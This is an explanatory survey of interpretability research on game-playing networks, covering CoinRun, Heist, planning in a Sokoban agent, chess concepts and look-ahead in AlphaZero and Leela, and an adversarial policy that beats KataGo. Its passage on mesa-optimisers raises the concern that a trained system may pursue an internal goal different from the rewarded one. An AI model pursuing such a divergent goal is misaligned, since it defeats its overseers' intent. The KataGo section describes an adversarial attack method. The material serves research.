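CoinRun's generator varies the layout of levels but uses only a handful of pictures. Hilton and colleagues report that the low-level features of their best network seem to be mostly memorised colour configurations that pick out those pictures. In one case, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background appeared next to a wall, and the network responded to it as a coin, raising the estimated chance of success from 95% to 98% for a single step. The high-level features were mixtures of objects, which the researchers found hard to decipher. Both results fit the hypothesis, because the game's pictures and rules hardly vary, but they also mean that 100,000 levels produced readable features at only one level of abstraction.

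Feature visualisation gave another sign of shallowness. This method starts with random noise and changes the image step by step to activate a chosen unit as strongly as possible. In a network that classifies photographs, it can produce recognisable textures and parts of objects. In the CoinRun network, it produced featureless clouds of colour in every layer after the first. The researchers' explanation is that playing CoinRun does not require much visual ability. A network can solve the game with "simple visual shortcuts", such as detecting a few pixels in a certain arrangement. These shortcuts work on images from the game but behave unpredictably on the much wider range of images that the method searches.

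Hilton and colleagues then tried to make the images more diverse by retraining the network on a version of CoinRun with procedurally generated pictures, and also by adding noise. Neither noticeably improved the visualisations. This doesn't fit the hypothesis well, since greater low-level diversity should have made the low-level features easier to interpret. Hilton and colleagues suggested that diversity may have to be judged relative to what the task requires, because the network could use simple shortcuts to tell even the varied pictures apart.

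That may well be right, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. Unless researchers can specify in advance how much diversity a task requires, they can attribute any failure to a lack of diversity in training. The visualisation method, which had already struggled with Atari agents, may also have contributed to the failure.

Adding more levels also does not remove a correlation that holds in all of them, such as the one between the coin and the long wall at the end of every CoinRun level. Suppose the value should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view. Hilton and colleagues point out that a network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or 3% for the coin and −1% for the wall, with much the same effect. This is their best guess about why some attributions had the wrong sign. To break the correlation, the training levels would need to vary the coin's position relative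 to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over just the last fifth of each training level made an agent robust to coins anywhere.

### Tests since 2021

Later studies have tested parts of the hypothesis, mostly indirectly. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) measured how specific a network's features are to its training levels without relying on human ratings. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The mutual information between the features Z and the level's identity L, written I(Z; L), is high when one can tell from the features which level the agent is playing.

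They also derived a limit on the generalisation gap, meaning the average return on training levels minus the average return on all levels:

gap ≤ √(2D² × I(Z; L) / N),

where N is the number of training levels and D/2 is at least as large as any value the agent can have. The limit shrinks when the features carry less information about the level, but it also shrinks when N grows. Take a coin worth 1, so that D = 2, and ignore discounting. Features that identify every level perfectly have I(Z; L) = ln N. The limit is then about 61 percentage points for 100 levels and about 3 for 100,000. The gaps that Hilton and colleagues observed, 36 to 38 points and less than half a point, fall within these limits.

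With 100,000 training levels, the gap between training and test performance has to be small even if the features still identify every training level. A small gap is good evidence that the agent's behaviour generalises, but it does not show that training has removed the level-specific features.

Garcin and colleagues also found that the value function and the policy tend to use different information. They trained PPO agents on Procgen with separate policy and value networks and compared them with agents that used shared features. Information about the level was 20% lower in the separate policy network than in the shared features, and 35% higher in the separate value network. This makes sense because the value depends on everything still to come in a level, while the next action often depends only on what is nearby. Hilton and colleagues used a network whose policy and value function shared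 nearly all their layers, and they chose features by their effect on the value. Their method may therefore have made policies trained on few levels look more dependent on memorised detail than they were. This cannot fully explain the apparent dependence, since those policies failed on more than a third of new levels.

Another result from the same study supports the importance of diversity. Some algorithms periodically train the policy network to predict values as well, and in these experiments the extra training improved performance only when each update used a large and varied batch of experience. Garcin and colleagues concluded that a policy benefits from information that holds across levels, and that this matters more than whether the information concerns values or the game's dynamics. They mainly compared algorithms and training objectives, so their results do not replace the experiment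 on the number of levels.

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which summarises a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, resembles the CoinRun study more closely. It concerns Heist, a Procgen game in which the agent walks through a maze and collects up to three keys to unlock the way to a gem. The network had five convolutional layers, modelled on Hilton and colleagues' design. Trained on an unlimited supply of levels, it earned an average reward of 9.99 out of 10. The small network did not learn a successful policy from the usual few hundred levels.

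In Keshari's Heist results, what agents learned from only 200 training levels did not measurably help them on new ones. After 25 million steps, they averaged 6.94 on the training levels, compared with 3.54 for random play. On new levels they averaged 3.00, compared with 3.15 for random play. The two studies differ in network and length of training as well as in the number of levels, so the contrast does not isolate the effect of diversity.

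The diversity hypothesis predicts that the Heist network trained on unlimited levels would have clear object detectors. It had some in its first layer, where several channels each responded to a particular key or to the gem, but not in later layers. The thesis tested this by placing each key and the gem in turn at the end of the same corridor and recording the activations as the agent approached. The same channels were active every time, and their activations followed nearly the same course but differed in strength. The average correlations were 0.96 in one layer and 0.93 in the next. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a longer list of features of which few are active at once, did not separate the objects either.

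This counts against a simple reading of "if", but the fixed order of the keys in Heist may explain it. The agent has to collect the blue key first, then green, then red. Only the positions of the keys vary from level to level, so the network can succeed in training without representing "the blue key" separately from "the first thing to collect". On this reading, the network separated only the things that varied between levels, as the hypothesis predicts. Training the same network on a version of Heist with a random key order would test this explanation.

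### Whether interpretable features are general

The Heist network also raises a problem with the hypothesis's terms, because being interpretable and being general are different properties. The network's features worked on endless new mazes, so they were general in the sense that matters for performance, but they did not match the objects a person would name. Other features are easy to interpret but are shortcuts, such as the height of the opponent's paddle in Pong, or the number of steps left, which the CoinRun network trained on 100 levels seems to have tracked.

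Hilton and colleagues could reply that they claim only a tendency, and there is good reason to expect one. A network can recognise 100 particular levels by many accidental details, such as the corner of one background, and people have words for few of these details. A feature that works on 100,000 levels has to track something that recurs in all of them, and in CoinRun the things that recur are mostly objects. Readable features would then be a sign of general features, though not a reliable one. Hilton and colleagues list the relationship between diversity, interpretability and generalisation as an open question.

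This reply is convincing for CoinRun, where the useful regularities happen to be things people already recognise. It is less convincing for the patterns that Atari agents seem to respond to in Korkmaz's experiments. Those patterns may recur across many images and still mean nothing to a person. Hilton and colleagues also raise this possibility, and ask whether the hard-to-read features that arise without diversity are related to such non-robust features and whether they persist with it.

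Researchers could use Procgen to separate the two properties. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) notes that some Procgen games draw on a much wider range of pictures and backgrounds than others. Researchers could vary the pictures, layouts and rules one at a time, measure level-specific information as Garcin and colleagues did, and ask people who don't know how the networks were trained to rate the features. If the diversity hypothesis is right, varied pictures should improve the features in the early layers and varied rules should improve those in the late layers, provided that the task can't be solved without these features.

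## The case that networks learn to plan: Sokoban

The readable features of the CoinRun network represent what is currently on the screen, and an agent can use them without looking ahead. Much of the evidence that networks can learn to look ahead comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which heuristics that don't account for the consequences of a move often fail.

### Why greedy rules fail

A Sokoban player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The version discussed here has a playable area of 8 by 8 squares, with four boxes and four targets. Moving into a box pushes it one square, if the square beyond is free. The player cannot pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner stays there, and the level is lost if that corner is not a target. The general puzzle is PSPACE-complete, which roughly means that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of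 memory. No known method is fast on every large level.

The agent receives +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for completing the level and a small penalty for each step. A greedy rule such as "push the nearest box onto the nearest target" collects some of this reward quickly. But suppose a target lies in the mouth of a corridor one square wide, with a box beside it, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the near target earns +1 immediately but blocks the corridor, so the agent can never reach the other box or earn the +10 for completing the level. The agent should first push the near box out of the way, even though that earns no immediate reward.

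Memorising solutions doesn't help much either. Researchers usually train Sokoban agents on Boxoban, a DeepMind collection with 900,000 training levels, and test them on levels outside the training set. The main agent in this section solved 97.3% of such levels. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of its success, but the agent could be planning or relying on many good heuristics.

### The DRC agent and time to think

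Programs that plan usually have a model of the game and a procedure for searching it. DeepMind's MuZero, for example, learns a model that predicts the results of moves, and its designers wrote the search procedure by hand. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez et al., 2019) introduced an agent with neither. It is "model-free", meaning nobody gives it a model of the game or trains a separate one for it.

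The agent's network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next and learns what to store in it. In a ConvLSTM, the memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each of the 64 squares, and convolutions update each square's numbers from the 3 by 3 patch around it. The best-studied version has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. The network also passes around a summary of the whole board, so some information can cross the board in a single tick.

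The behavioural sign of planning is that the agent solves more levels when it has extra time to compute before its first move. Researchers can provide this time by holding the agent still and giving the network the same image repeatedly. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agent's solve rate improved by 4.7% when the network received the first image ten times.

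The agent also gains time on its own. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues for the 2026 ICLR conference, shows the agent pacing in circles before it starts to move a box, mostly near the beginning of a level. Each step in their version of the game reduces the reward by 0.1, so two extra steps reduce it by 0.2. Ignoring discounting, those steps are worthwhile if they raise the chance of earning the final reward of 10 by more than two percentage points.

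*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports a more specific test, using levels like the corridor example above with corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares. If the agent works backwards from the far end, it should need more thinking in longer corridors before it stops making the greedy move. As predicted, the number of extra thinking steps it needed to solve at least half of the levels rose with corridor length, from none for 2 squares to one for 6, two for 10 and three for 14.

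This is hard to explain with a fixed list of reactions to the board. But many computations take time to settle, and heuristics that pass information slowly across a grid might show the same pattern. Bush and colleagues therefore looked inside the network.

### What would count as planning

Bush and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. The definition covers only planning at the moment of decision, so it excludes methods that use a model only during training. It resembles definitions in neuroscience and classical AI. It differs from the usual definition in reinforcement learning mainly by not requiring an explicit model of the world, because that requirement would exclude every model-free agent.

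To look for plans, the researchers had to guess what form they take. In Sokoban, what happens on a square depends on the neighbouring squares, so they guessed that the network would store its plans square by square. They chose two concepts:

- the direction from which the agent will next enter the square
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square

Each concept has five possible values, which are the four directions and "never". The correct value depends on the agent's later behaviour, so the researchers could only fill it in after watching the rest of the episode. The values also change during the game. For example, once the agent has pushed a box off a square for the last time, the box concept for that square becomes "never".

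### Reading a plan from the network's memory

The probes were very small. For each possible value k, a probe computes a score

lₖ = wₖ · g,

where g is the list of 32 numbers that the network stores for one square and wₖ is a list of 32 learned weights. The value with the highest score is the prediction. Five values with 32 weights each make 160 parameters, which leaves little room for the probe to work out a solution of its own. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others.

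Plain accuracy would be misleading, because the answer is "never" for roughly four squares in five in the case of the agent's movements and nine in ten in the case of boxes. Bush and colleagues used the macro F1 score instead. For each value, F1 combines the share of the probe's predictions that are correct with the share of the true cases that it finds, and macro F1 is the average over the five values. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw observation. The scores below are averages of the F1 scores they give for each value, with the network's second layer as the example:

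| What the probe reads | Agent's next entry | Next box push |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One square of the observation | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 3 by 3 squares of the observation | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| One square of the memory | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 3 by 3 squares of the memory | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The first baseline is easy to beat, because the contents of a single square reveal almost nothing about where a box will go. The second is a fairer comparison, and it scores only about half as high as a probe that reads the memory. Reading more of the memory barely improves the score, which suggests that the network stores each square's part of the plan at that square. These scores show that information about future moves is present in a simple form but, as with any probe, they don't show whether the network uses it.

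A probe can find only the concepts it is trained to predict. Bush and colleagues tried some alternatives. The direction in which the agent will leave a square, and the direction from which a box will arrive, were harder to read from a single square. They also tested whether the network stores a list of future actions, such as "left in two steps, up in three". Probes with 10,240 parameters, reading a whole layer of memory, predicted such actions only slightly better than the baseline. The plan therefore looks like a map with arrows on it rather than a list of moves. This is a slightly awkward fit for the definition of a plan as a sequence, because the arrows do not fully determine the order in which the agent will follow them.

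### How the plan develops

When the researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once. Some routes also changed. In one level, the early arrows led a box down a corridor that it would have blocked, but a few ticks later they followed a longer route that left the corridor open. In another, the routes for two boxes first led to the same target, then one switched to another.

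Bush and colleagues take such changes as signs that the agent evaluates its plans. They describe the agent as "realising" that a route is infeasible, but the pictures show only that the arrows changed. The pictures are also selected examples from levels the researchers made by hand so that the plans would be easy to see.

In some examples, the network drew routes on boards unlike any in training, including levels with five or six boxes and levels with no player. In some of the levels with no player, the routes later faded away for reasons the researchers could not explain. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the arrows changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the arrows switched to it in three of the five examples shown and stayed on the longer route in the other two.

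In a more systematic test over 1,000 episodes, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, and applied the probes after each tick. The macro F1 scores rose over these ticks. They read this as the plan improving, but the scores measure how well the arrows match what the agent later does, so an agent that settled on a bad plan and followed it would also score well. The result shows that the network approaches a decision over several ticks. The extra levels that the agent solves are the evidence that its decisions also improve.

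### Steering the agent onto a longer route

To test whether the agent acts on these arrows, the researchers changed them. A probe's weights wₖ form a direction in the network's memory, and adding them to the numbers for a square,

g′ = g + wₖ,

pushes that square towards the value k. The researchers built one set of levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and another in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. It normally took the shorter option in both. They then added the "never" direction to the squares of the short route, and the appropriate arrow to the first square of the long one. An intervention succeeded only if the agent completed the level by the long route.

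There were 200 levels of each kind, made from 25 designs by rotation and reflection. The researchers repeated each intervention with five separately trained probes, and with five random probes scaled to a similar size. The table gives the average percentage of successes, with the standard deviation in brackets:

| Layer changed | Agent's path: trained | Agent's path: random | Box's route: trained | Box's route: random |
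| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6 (0.5) | 33.7 (32.7) | 56.2 (1.4) | 31.5 (13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1 (1.9) | 29.8 (36.8) | 72.7 (1.1) | 30.9 (25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8 (0.0) | 27.8 (37.9) | 80.6 (2.4) | 4.1 (5.4) |

The trained probes did much better on average, but results for the random ones varied widely. For the agent's path in layer 3, the random probes averaged 27.8 with a standard deviation of 37.9, which is possible only if at least one of the five succeeded on more than two-thirds of the levels. Any disturbance on the short path may sometimes send the agent the other way, so success with one trained probe would have proved little. The better evidence is that all five gave nearly the same high result.

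Success fell when the researchers left the short route alone and added only the arrow on the long one, and it fell much more for the agent's path than for the box's route. So the intervention on the agent's path works largely by closing off squares, as an extra wall would. That still affects a plan, but it is weaker evidence that the agent follows the arrows.

A further experiment used the intervention to improve the agent's play. Without extra thinking time, the agent solved none of 200 levels of the corridor type. When the researchers added an arrow leading into the corridor, or one pushing the near box out of the way, the agent could solve levels it otherwise failed. The effect depended on the layer. In layer 2, for example, the arrow for the agent worked well, but the arrow for the box did no better than a random change. Disruption alone is a less convincing explanation here, because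 the agent still had to complete the level.

Bush and colleagues also saved copies of the network during the first 50 million steps of training. The copies whose plans were easiest to decode also gained the most from extra computing time. This is weaker evidence, since many things improve together early in training.

### From arrows to weights

Taufeeque and colleagues studied another DRC network with three layers and three ticks, trained for two billion steps, and found they could read its plan without probes. They examined all 96 channels of its hidden state, 32 in each layer. In many channels, a high value on a square means a box or the agent will move from that square in one particular direction. They counted 59 of these "path channels", including some that combine several directions. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, while others cover moves 10 to 50 steps away. This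 division partly solves the problem of order. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a short-term channel holds the first push and a long-term channel holds the second until the first is over.

To check that the plan is stored in the path channels, they erased what channels had carried over from the previous step, so that the network had to recompute it from the current image. Erasing this from the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because the path group was larger, they also tested random groups of 37 path channels, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%.

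They also edited channels to make the agent take a different next action. Editing the channels for box movements succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a probe. The figures for the agent's own movements were 53.2% and 20.7%. Editing the channels that hold only the next action succeeded almost every time, but this is weak evidence of planning because those channels pass the chosen action to the output.

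The network represents the plan in particular channels, so the weights between those channels show how it builds the plan. In a simplified example, seven squares lie in a row, with a box on square 2 and its target on square 6. The agent has to push the box right from squares 2, 3, 4 and 5.

1. The first layers of the network detect the box and the target. They activate the "right" channel on square 2, where the route has to start, and on square 5, where it has to end.
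2. Small grids of weights, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels, copy activity to neighbouring squares. One kernel extends the route forwards from square 2 to square 3, and another extends it backwards from square 5 to square 4. The two halves now meet.
3. Other kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, which produces turns. They are weaker, so routes tend to run straight until something stops them.

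Walls produce negative values in the path channels. If there is a wall on square 4, the kernels that extend a route also spread these negative values to square 3 and then square 2, where they cancel the plan to push right. If another route starts by going down, it can then take over. The channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, so normally only the strongest stays active. When the researchers removed the connections between two competing channels, both routes stayed active.

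In one 20 by 20 level, the network extended a route backwards from the target, ran into a wall and switched to another route. When the researchers forced the negative values at the wall to be positive, the network continued the first route through the wall. They repeated the test on cases from 512 levels where part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a square with negative values. Making those values positive stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones.

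This is the best evidence for the second condition, evaluation. Bush and colleagues' pictures show a route disappearing and a better one replacing it. Here, for one kind of dead end, we also know what makes the route disappear, and when that cause is removed, the route stays.

The two studies used different networks but are not fully independent, because Adrià Garriga-Alonso of the research organisation FAR.AI is an author of both. Taufeeque and colleagues also examined four more networks, trained from different random starting points. They found path channels and extension kernels in all four, and clear mutual suppression between directions in most. They labelled the channels in these networks with an automatic method that agreed only moderately with their own labels on the original network.

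### How the network chooses between routes

The reward includes a penalty for every step, so a good planner should prefer short routes. The network usually takes short routes, but apparently without measuring their length. It extends routes about one square at a time, so a short route normally connects first and then suppresses the alternatives.

To separate the two explanations, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two unfinished routes in its memory. One was 13 squares long and the other 7, and both stopped two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route, which reached the target with higher activation. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter route two squares short, the network chose the shorter one.

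Connecting first is therefore a proxy for being shorter, and it works well as long as every route starts from nothing. The same mechanism may explain why Bush and colleagues' agent sometimes ignored a shortcut that opened when a wall disappeared, since a finished route would already have been suppressing its rivals. Bush and colleagues suggested that the agent treats some routes as complete and stops searching. If so, the agent can plan and still rely on a cue that only correlates with what the reward requires.

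Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser, a term that Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that pursues a goal by internal search. The worry is that this goal may differ from the one that training rewarded, though in this network the difference seems harmless. Calling it a mesa-optimiser depends on treating the strength of a route as a measure of its value, and in their conference slides Taufeeque and colleagues speak more cautiously of "sort of a value function".

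### What remains unexplained

Of the 96 channels, 21 have no label. Taufeeque and colleagues describe these as not very useful. Some of the labels on the other channels explain only part of what those channels do. The researchers also predicted each channel's activity from the objects on the board and the future moves. The correlation between predicted and actual activity was 66% for box channels, 48% for channels that combine several directions and 40% for the unlabelled ones. They regard these figures as lower bounds, because the method cannot capture plans that are still developing or that the network has rejected.

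They also cannot explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, which it sometimes does halfway through a route to save steps. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can change which plan the network follows, even when the change should not matter. The cause may be a crude heuristic of the kind sceptics would expect.

The spread of negative values from walls also doesn't by itself explain how the network detects harder dead ends. In the case the researchers traced in detail, a route runs into a wall, which is visible on the square itself. But Bush and colleagues' examples include routes that fail because the agent could not get behind the box to push it, or because the box would cut the agent off from another part of the level. Detecting these requires information about where the agent could walk after several pushes.

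The search also has a limited range. The network solves a zigzag level on grids of up to 15 by 15 squares but not on larger ones, because activity fades as the route gets longer. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the hidden state by 1.2, the network solved zigzags of up to 25 by 25. Scaling the weights further could make the plans chaotic. So the failure on larger grids came from the strength of the signal, which training had adjusted to small boards, and not from the rule for extending a route.

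### Planning, or a local rule that suits a grid?

Each kernel looks only at a 3 by 3 patch and copies activity to the next square, but this is compatible with planning because standard search methods can also consist of simple local steps. One way to find the shortest path through a maze is to mark the exit, then every open square next to it, then every open square next to those, until the marks reach the start. No single step requires looking ahead, but the finished marks show which way to go from anywhere in the maze. The DRC network does something similar, except that its routes also compete and failed ones fade.

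The objection is stronger against the claim that the network simulates the game. Neither study shows that it represents the whole board as it would look after the third push. It represents where boxes will travel and some of the consequences, such as a wall blocking a route. This satisfies Bush and colleagues' definition, which requires only that the agent predict the consequences of its actions in some way. Someone who reserves the word "planning" for stepping through imagined future positions could reasonably say that the case is unproven. Researchers working on chess have looked for evidence of something closer to that.

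The architecture clearly helps. Liang and colleagues pointed out that DQN's design contained knowledge about Atari games, and the DRC's design suits Sokoban even better. The DRC's memory has the same shape as the board, and the network applies the same rule at every square, several times before each move. The network still had to learn through training what to store on each square, how to extend a route in each direction and what to do at a wall.

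Bush and colleagues tested how much of this design is necessary, starting with two other DRC agents that they trained for 100 million steps. One had a single layer and nine ticks per move. It solved 84.9% of new levels, and thinking time let it solve only another 0.8% of a set of harder levels. The other had nine layers and one tick per move, which makes it an ordinary recurrent network. It solved 94.2% of new levels, and thinking time let it solve another 5.3% of the harder set. In both agents, the researchers could read the two concepts and use them to steer behaviour.

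They also trained a ResNet, which has no memory and passes each image once through 24 blocks of layers. The arrows for boxes became clearer up to about the tenth block, and the arrows for the agent up to about the sixteenth, as if the network worked out the boxes' routes first and then the agent's. In two of the four levels they illustrate, a workable plan had formed by the tenth block. Interventions worked very well in the first block, although the probes were more accurate in later ones. So neither memory nor repeated ticks seems to be necessary, since a deep enough network can apply similar steps one after another. But all these networks were convolutional and kept a separate set of numbers for each square of the board, so the experiments do not show what a network without that advantage would learn.

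The second game was Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning there too, but describe the probing results as preliminary. They chose the game because the DRC's grid-shaped memory might have made Sokoban a special case. However, Mini PacMan also takes place on a grid, and each move affects mainly the nearby squares, so the same concern applies. They acknowledge that whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment remains an open question.

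## The case that one network holds both: board games

The Sokoban network could plan a route and still choose between routes by a proxy for their length. A fourth view holds that such mixtures are normal. A network that plays a complex game well may contain real concepts of the game, some ability to look ahead and many local rules that usually work. If so, researchers can't classify the whole network as shallow or deep, and have to test one feature in one kind of position at a time. Chess and Go suit this work because programs play them at a superhuman level and players have long had names for the important concepts.

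*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* (2024), a forum post by Sodium, makes the broadest case for local rules, though tentatively. It defines a heuristic as a simple, local and interpretable function learned from the training data, such as one that looks up a fact. In this account, each layer contains many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs.

This hypothesis doesn't rule out planning, because planning can consist of simple steps, as it does in the Sokoban network. The hypothesis is also hard to refute, since any computation can be broken down into simple steps if one allows enough of them. A more useful question is whether the steps together form a method that works wherever the game's rules apply, or only in familiar positions.

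### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, learns only from games against itself. Its network outputs a probability for each move and a value for the position. A separate procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. The search visits a move more often if the network gives it a high probability or if it has led to good positions, and AlphaZero usually plays the move with the most visits.

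Training adjusts the network's move probabilities p towards the share of visits π that each move received, by minimising

−Σ π(m) log p(m)

over the legal moves m. The network therefore learns to predict in a single pass what a search of 800 simulated continuations would recommend. The Atari and CoinRun agents had no such target. They had to learn from reward alone, whereas AlphaZero's network learns from an answer that already reflects looking ahead.

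In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, asked whether the network represents concepts that chess players use. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. Many concepts, such as mobility, threats and king safety, came from the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. They added 116 of their own, such as whether a position contains a fork.

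For each concept, layer and stage of training, they fitted a linear probe,

ĉ = w · z + b,

where z is the list of 16,384 activations in a layer. A penalty on the weights w kept most of them at zero. The positions came from human games. The score r² is 1 if the probe predicts the concept perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average.

Probes predicted Stockfish's overall score of a position poorly until about step 16,000 of the million training steps. From step 64,000, their r² was above 0.75 after the tenth layer, and it levelled off around step 128,000. Predictions of many other concepts began to improve at about step 32,000, and a second training run produced much the same pattern. Many of the concepts were easier to predict from the network's activations than from the raw board, so the network had computed something relevant to them.

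One concept was whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move. Probes predicted it better in later layers, which McGrath and colleagues took as evidence that the network looks at least one move ahead. The probes' mistakes also suggest look-ahead. In the 12 positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score erred most in White's favour, White could always take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can leave out such a capture because its search will find it, but the network seems to account for it before any search.

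McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe cannot distinguish a concept from something that merely accompanies it. Probes also did badly on several concepts about pawns, although the penalty on the weights may partly explain this, because there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces.

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering et al., 2022) studies both how AlphaZero represents concepts and how it uses them in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. It applies methods from research on language to concepts taught to beginners, such as the bridge, in which two stones share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent takes one of the cells, the player takes the other and connects the stones. A probe might detect every bridge on the board even if the agent fails to complete one under attack. Players had already observed that AlphaZero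 uses recognisable concepts without mastering them.

### Looking ahead in Leela Chess Zero

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested for look-ahead of more than one move in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They switched off its search so that only the policy network chose moves.

This network's developers trained it by supervised learning on the search results of an earlier Leela network, not on its own games. The target resembles AlphaZero's, but it came from another system's search. Any look-ahead inside the network is therefore good evidence that a network can learn to look ahead, but weaker evidence that trial and error alone would teach it to. The Sokoban agent is better evidence for the second claim because it had no search to copy.

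Leela's network is a transformer with 15 layers that keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. Components called attention heads move information between squares. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4, which is the third move if each player's turn counts as one.

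If the network looks ahead, information about the rook's move should affect its choice of the knight's move. To test this, the researchers changed a small detail of the position, such as one piece, in ways that altered Leela's preference but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original one, one square at a time. In layer 10, doing this on the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential other square reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

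They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Removing that one connection reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections between squares together. A simple probe predicted the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

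The experiments show that information about a later move influences the present one, but they don't show how general the mechanism is. The network could have learned stock combinations, in which a certain knight sacrifice goes with a certain rook move. The choice of puzzles makes this worry more serious, because the first two moves land on the same square in 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original collection. This usually happens when the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. Jenner and colleagues report weaker results on the remaining puzzles and suggest that parts of the network may specialise in sacrifices.

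They had also followed only one line of play in each puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network processes information about several lines of play and about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead depends strongly on the position, which fits the idea that look-ahead is one mechanism among several.

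### When caution overrides the right answer

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found cases where those mechanisms conflict. They switched off the later layers of the same Leela network and fed the activations from an intermediate layer to its output stage, to see which move it would choose if it stopped there. In many puzzles, the output from an intermediate layer favored the winning move, but the full network played a different one. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles".

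With many layers to check, an intermediate layer will sometimes rank the right move highest by luck. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found much the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The network's value output also seemed to favour the solution. In 97% of cases it was higher for the position after the winning move than for the one after the move the network chose.

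The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68% the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. The researchers suspected a learned preference for safety in the last layers. To test this, they calculated a direction in the activations corresponding to reducing the opponent's threats, then shifted the activations in the opposite direction just before the final layer. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, and random directions helped far less.

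This is strong evidence that caution contributes to the errors, but the intervention may do more than restore correct answers the network had already found. With it, the network also solved about a third of the general puzzles for which no layer had found the answer. Chess puzzles often reward sacrifices, so making the network more aggressive should help even on those puzzles.

The final layer is very useful in ordinary play. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the full network rated about 600 points higher than the version without the last layer. A cautious rule can therefore help on average and still be wrong in a particular position. The training target did not cause the failures on the forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on those puzzles, it gave the winning move 93% of the visits on average. Those positions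 had probably never come up in training.

### How Go programs lose a ring of stones

The chess errors involve a choice between two reasonable kinds of move. In Go, researchers found superhuman programs making a mistake an amateur would avoid.

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. An opponent who fills the last liberty captures the whole group. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learns by self-play, as AlphaZero does. They trained an adversary in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights.

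The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the strategy. The adversary builds a small group, KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones, and the adversary surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many opportunities to save the ring but takes none of them. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

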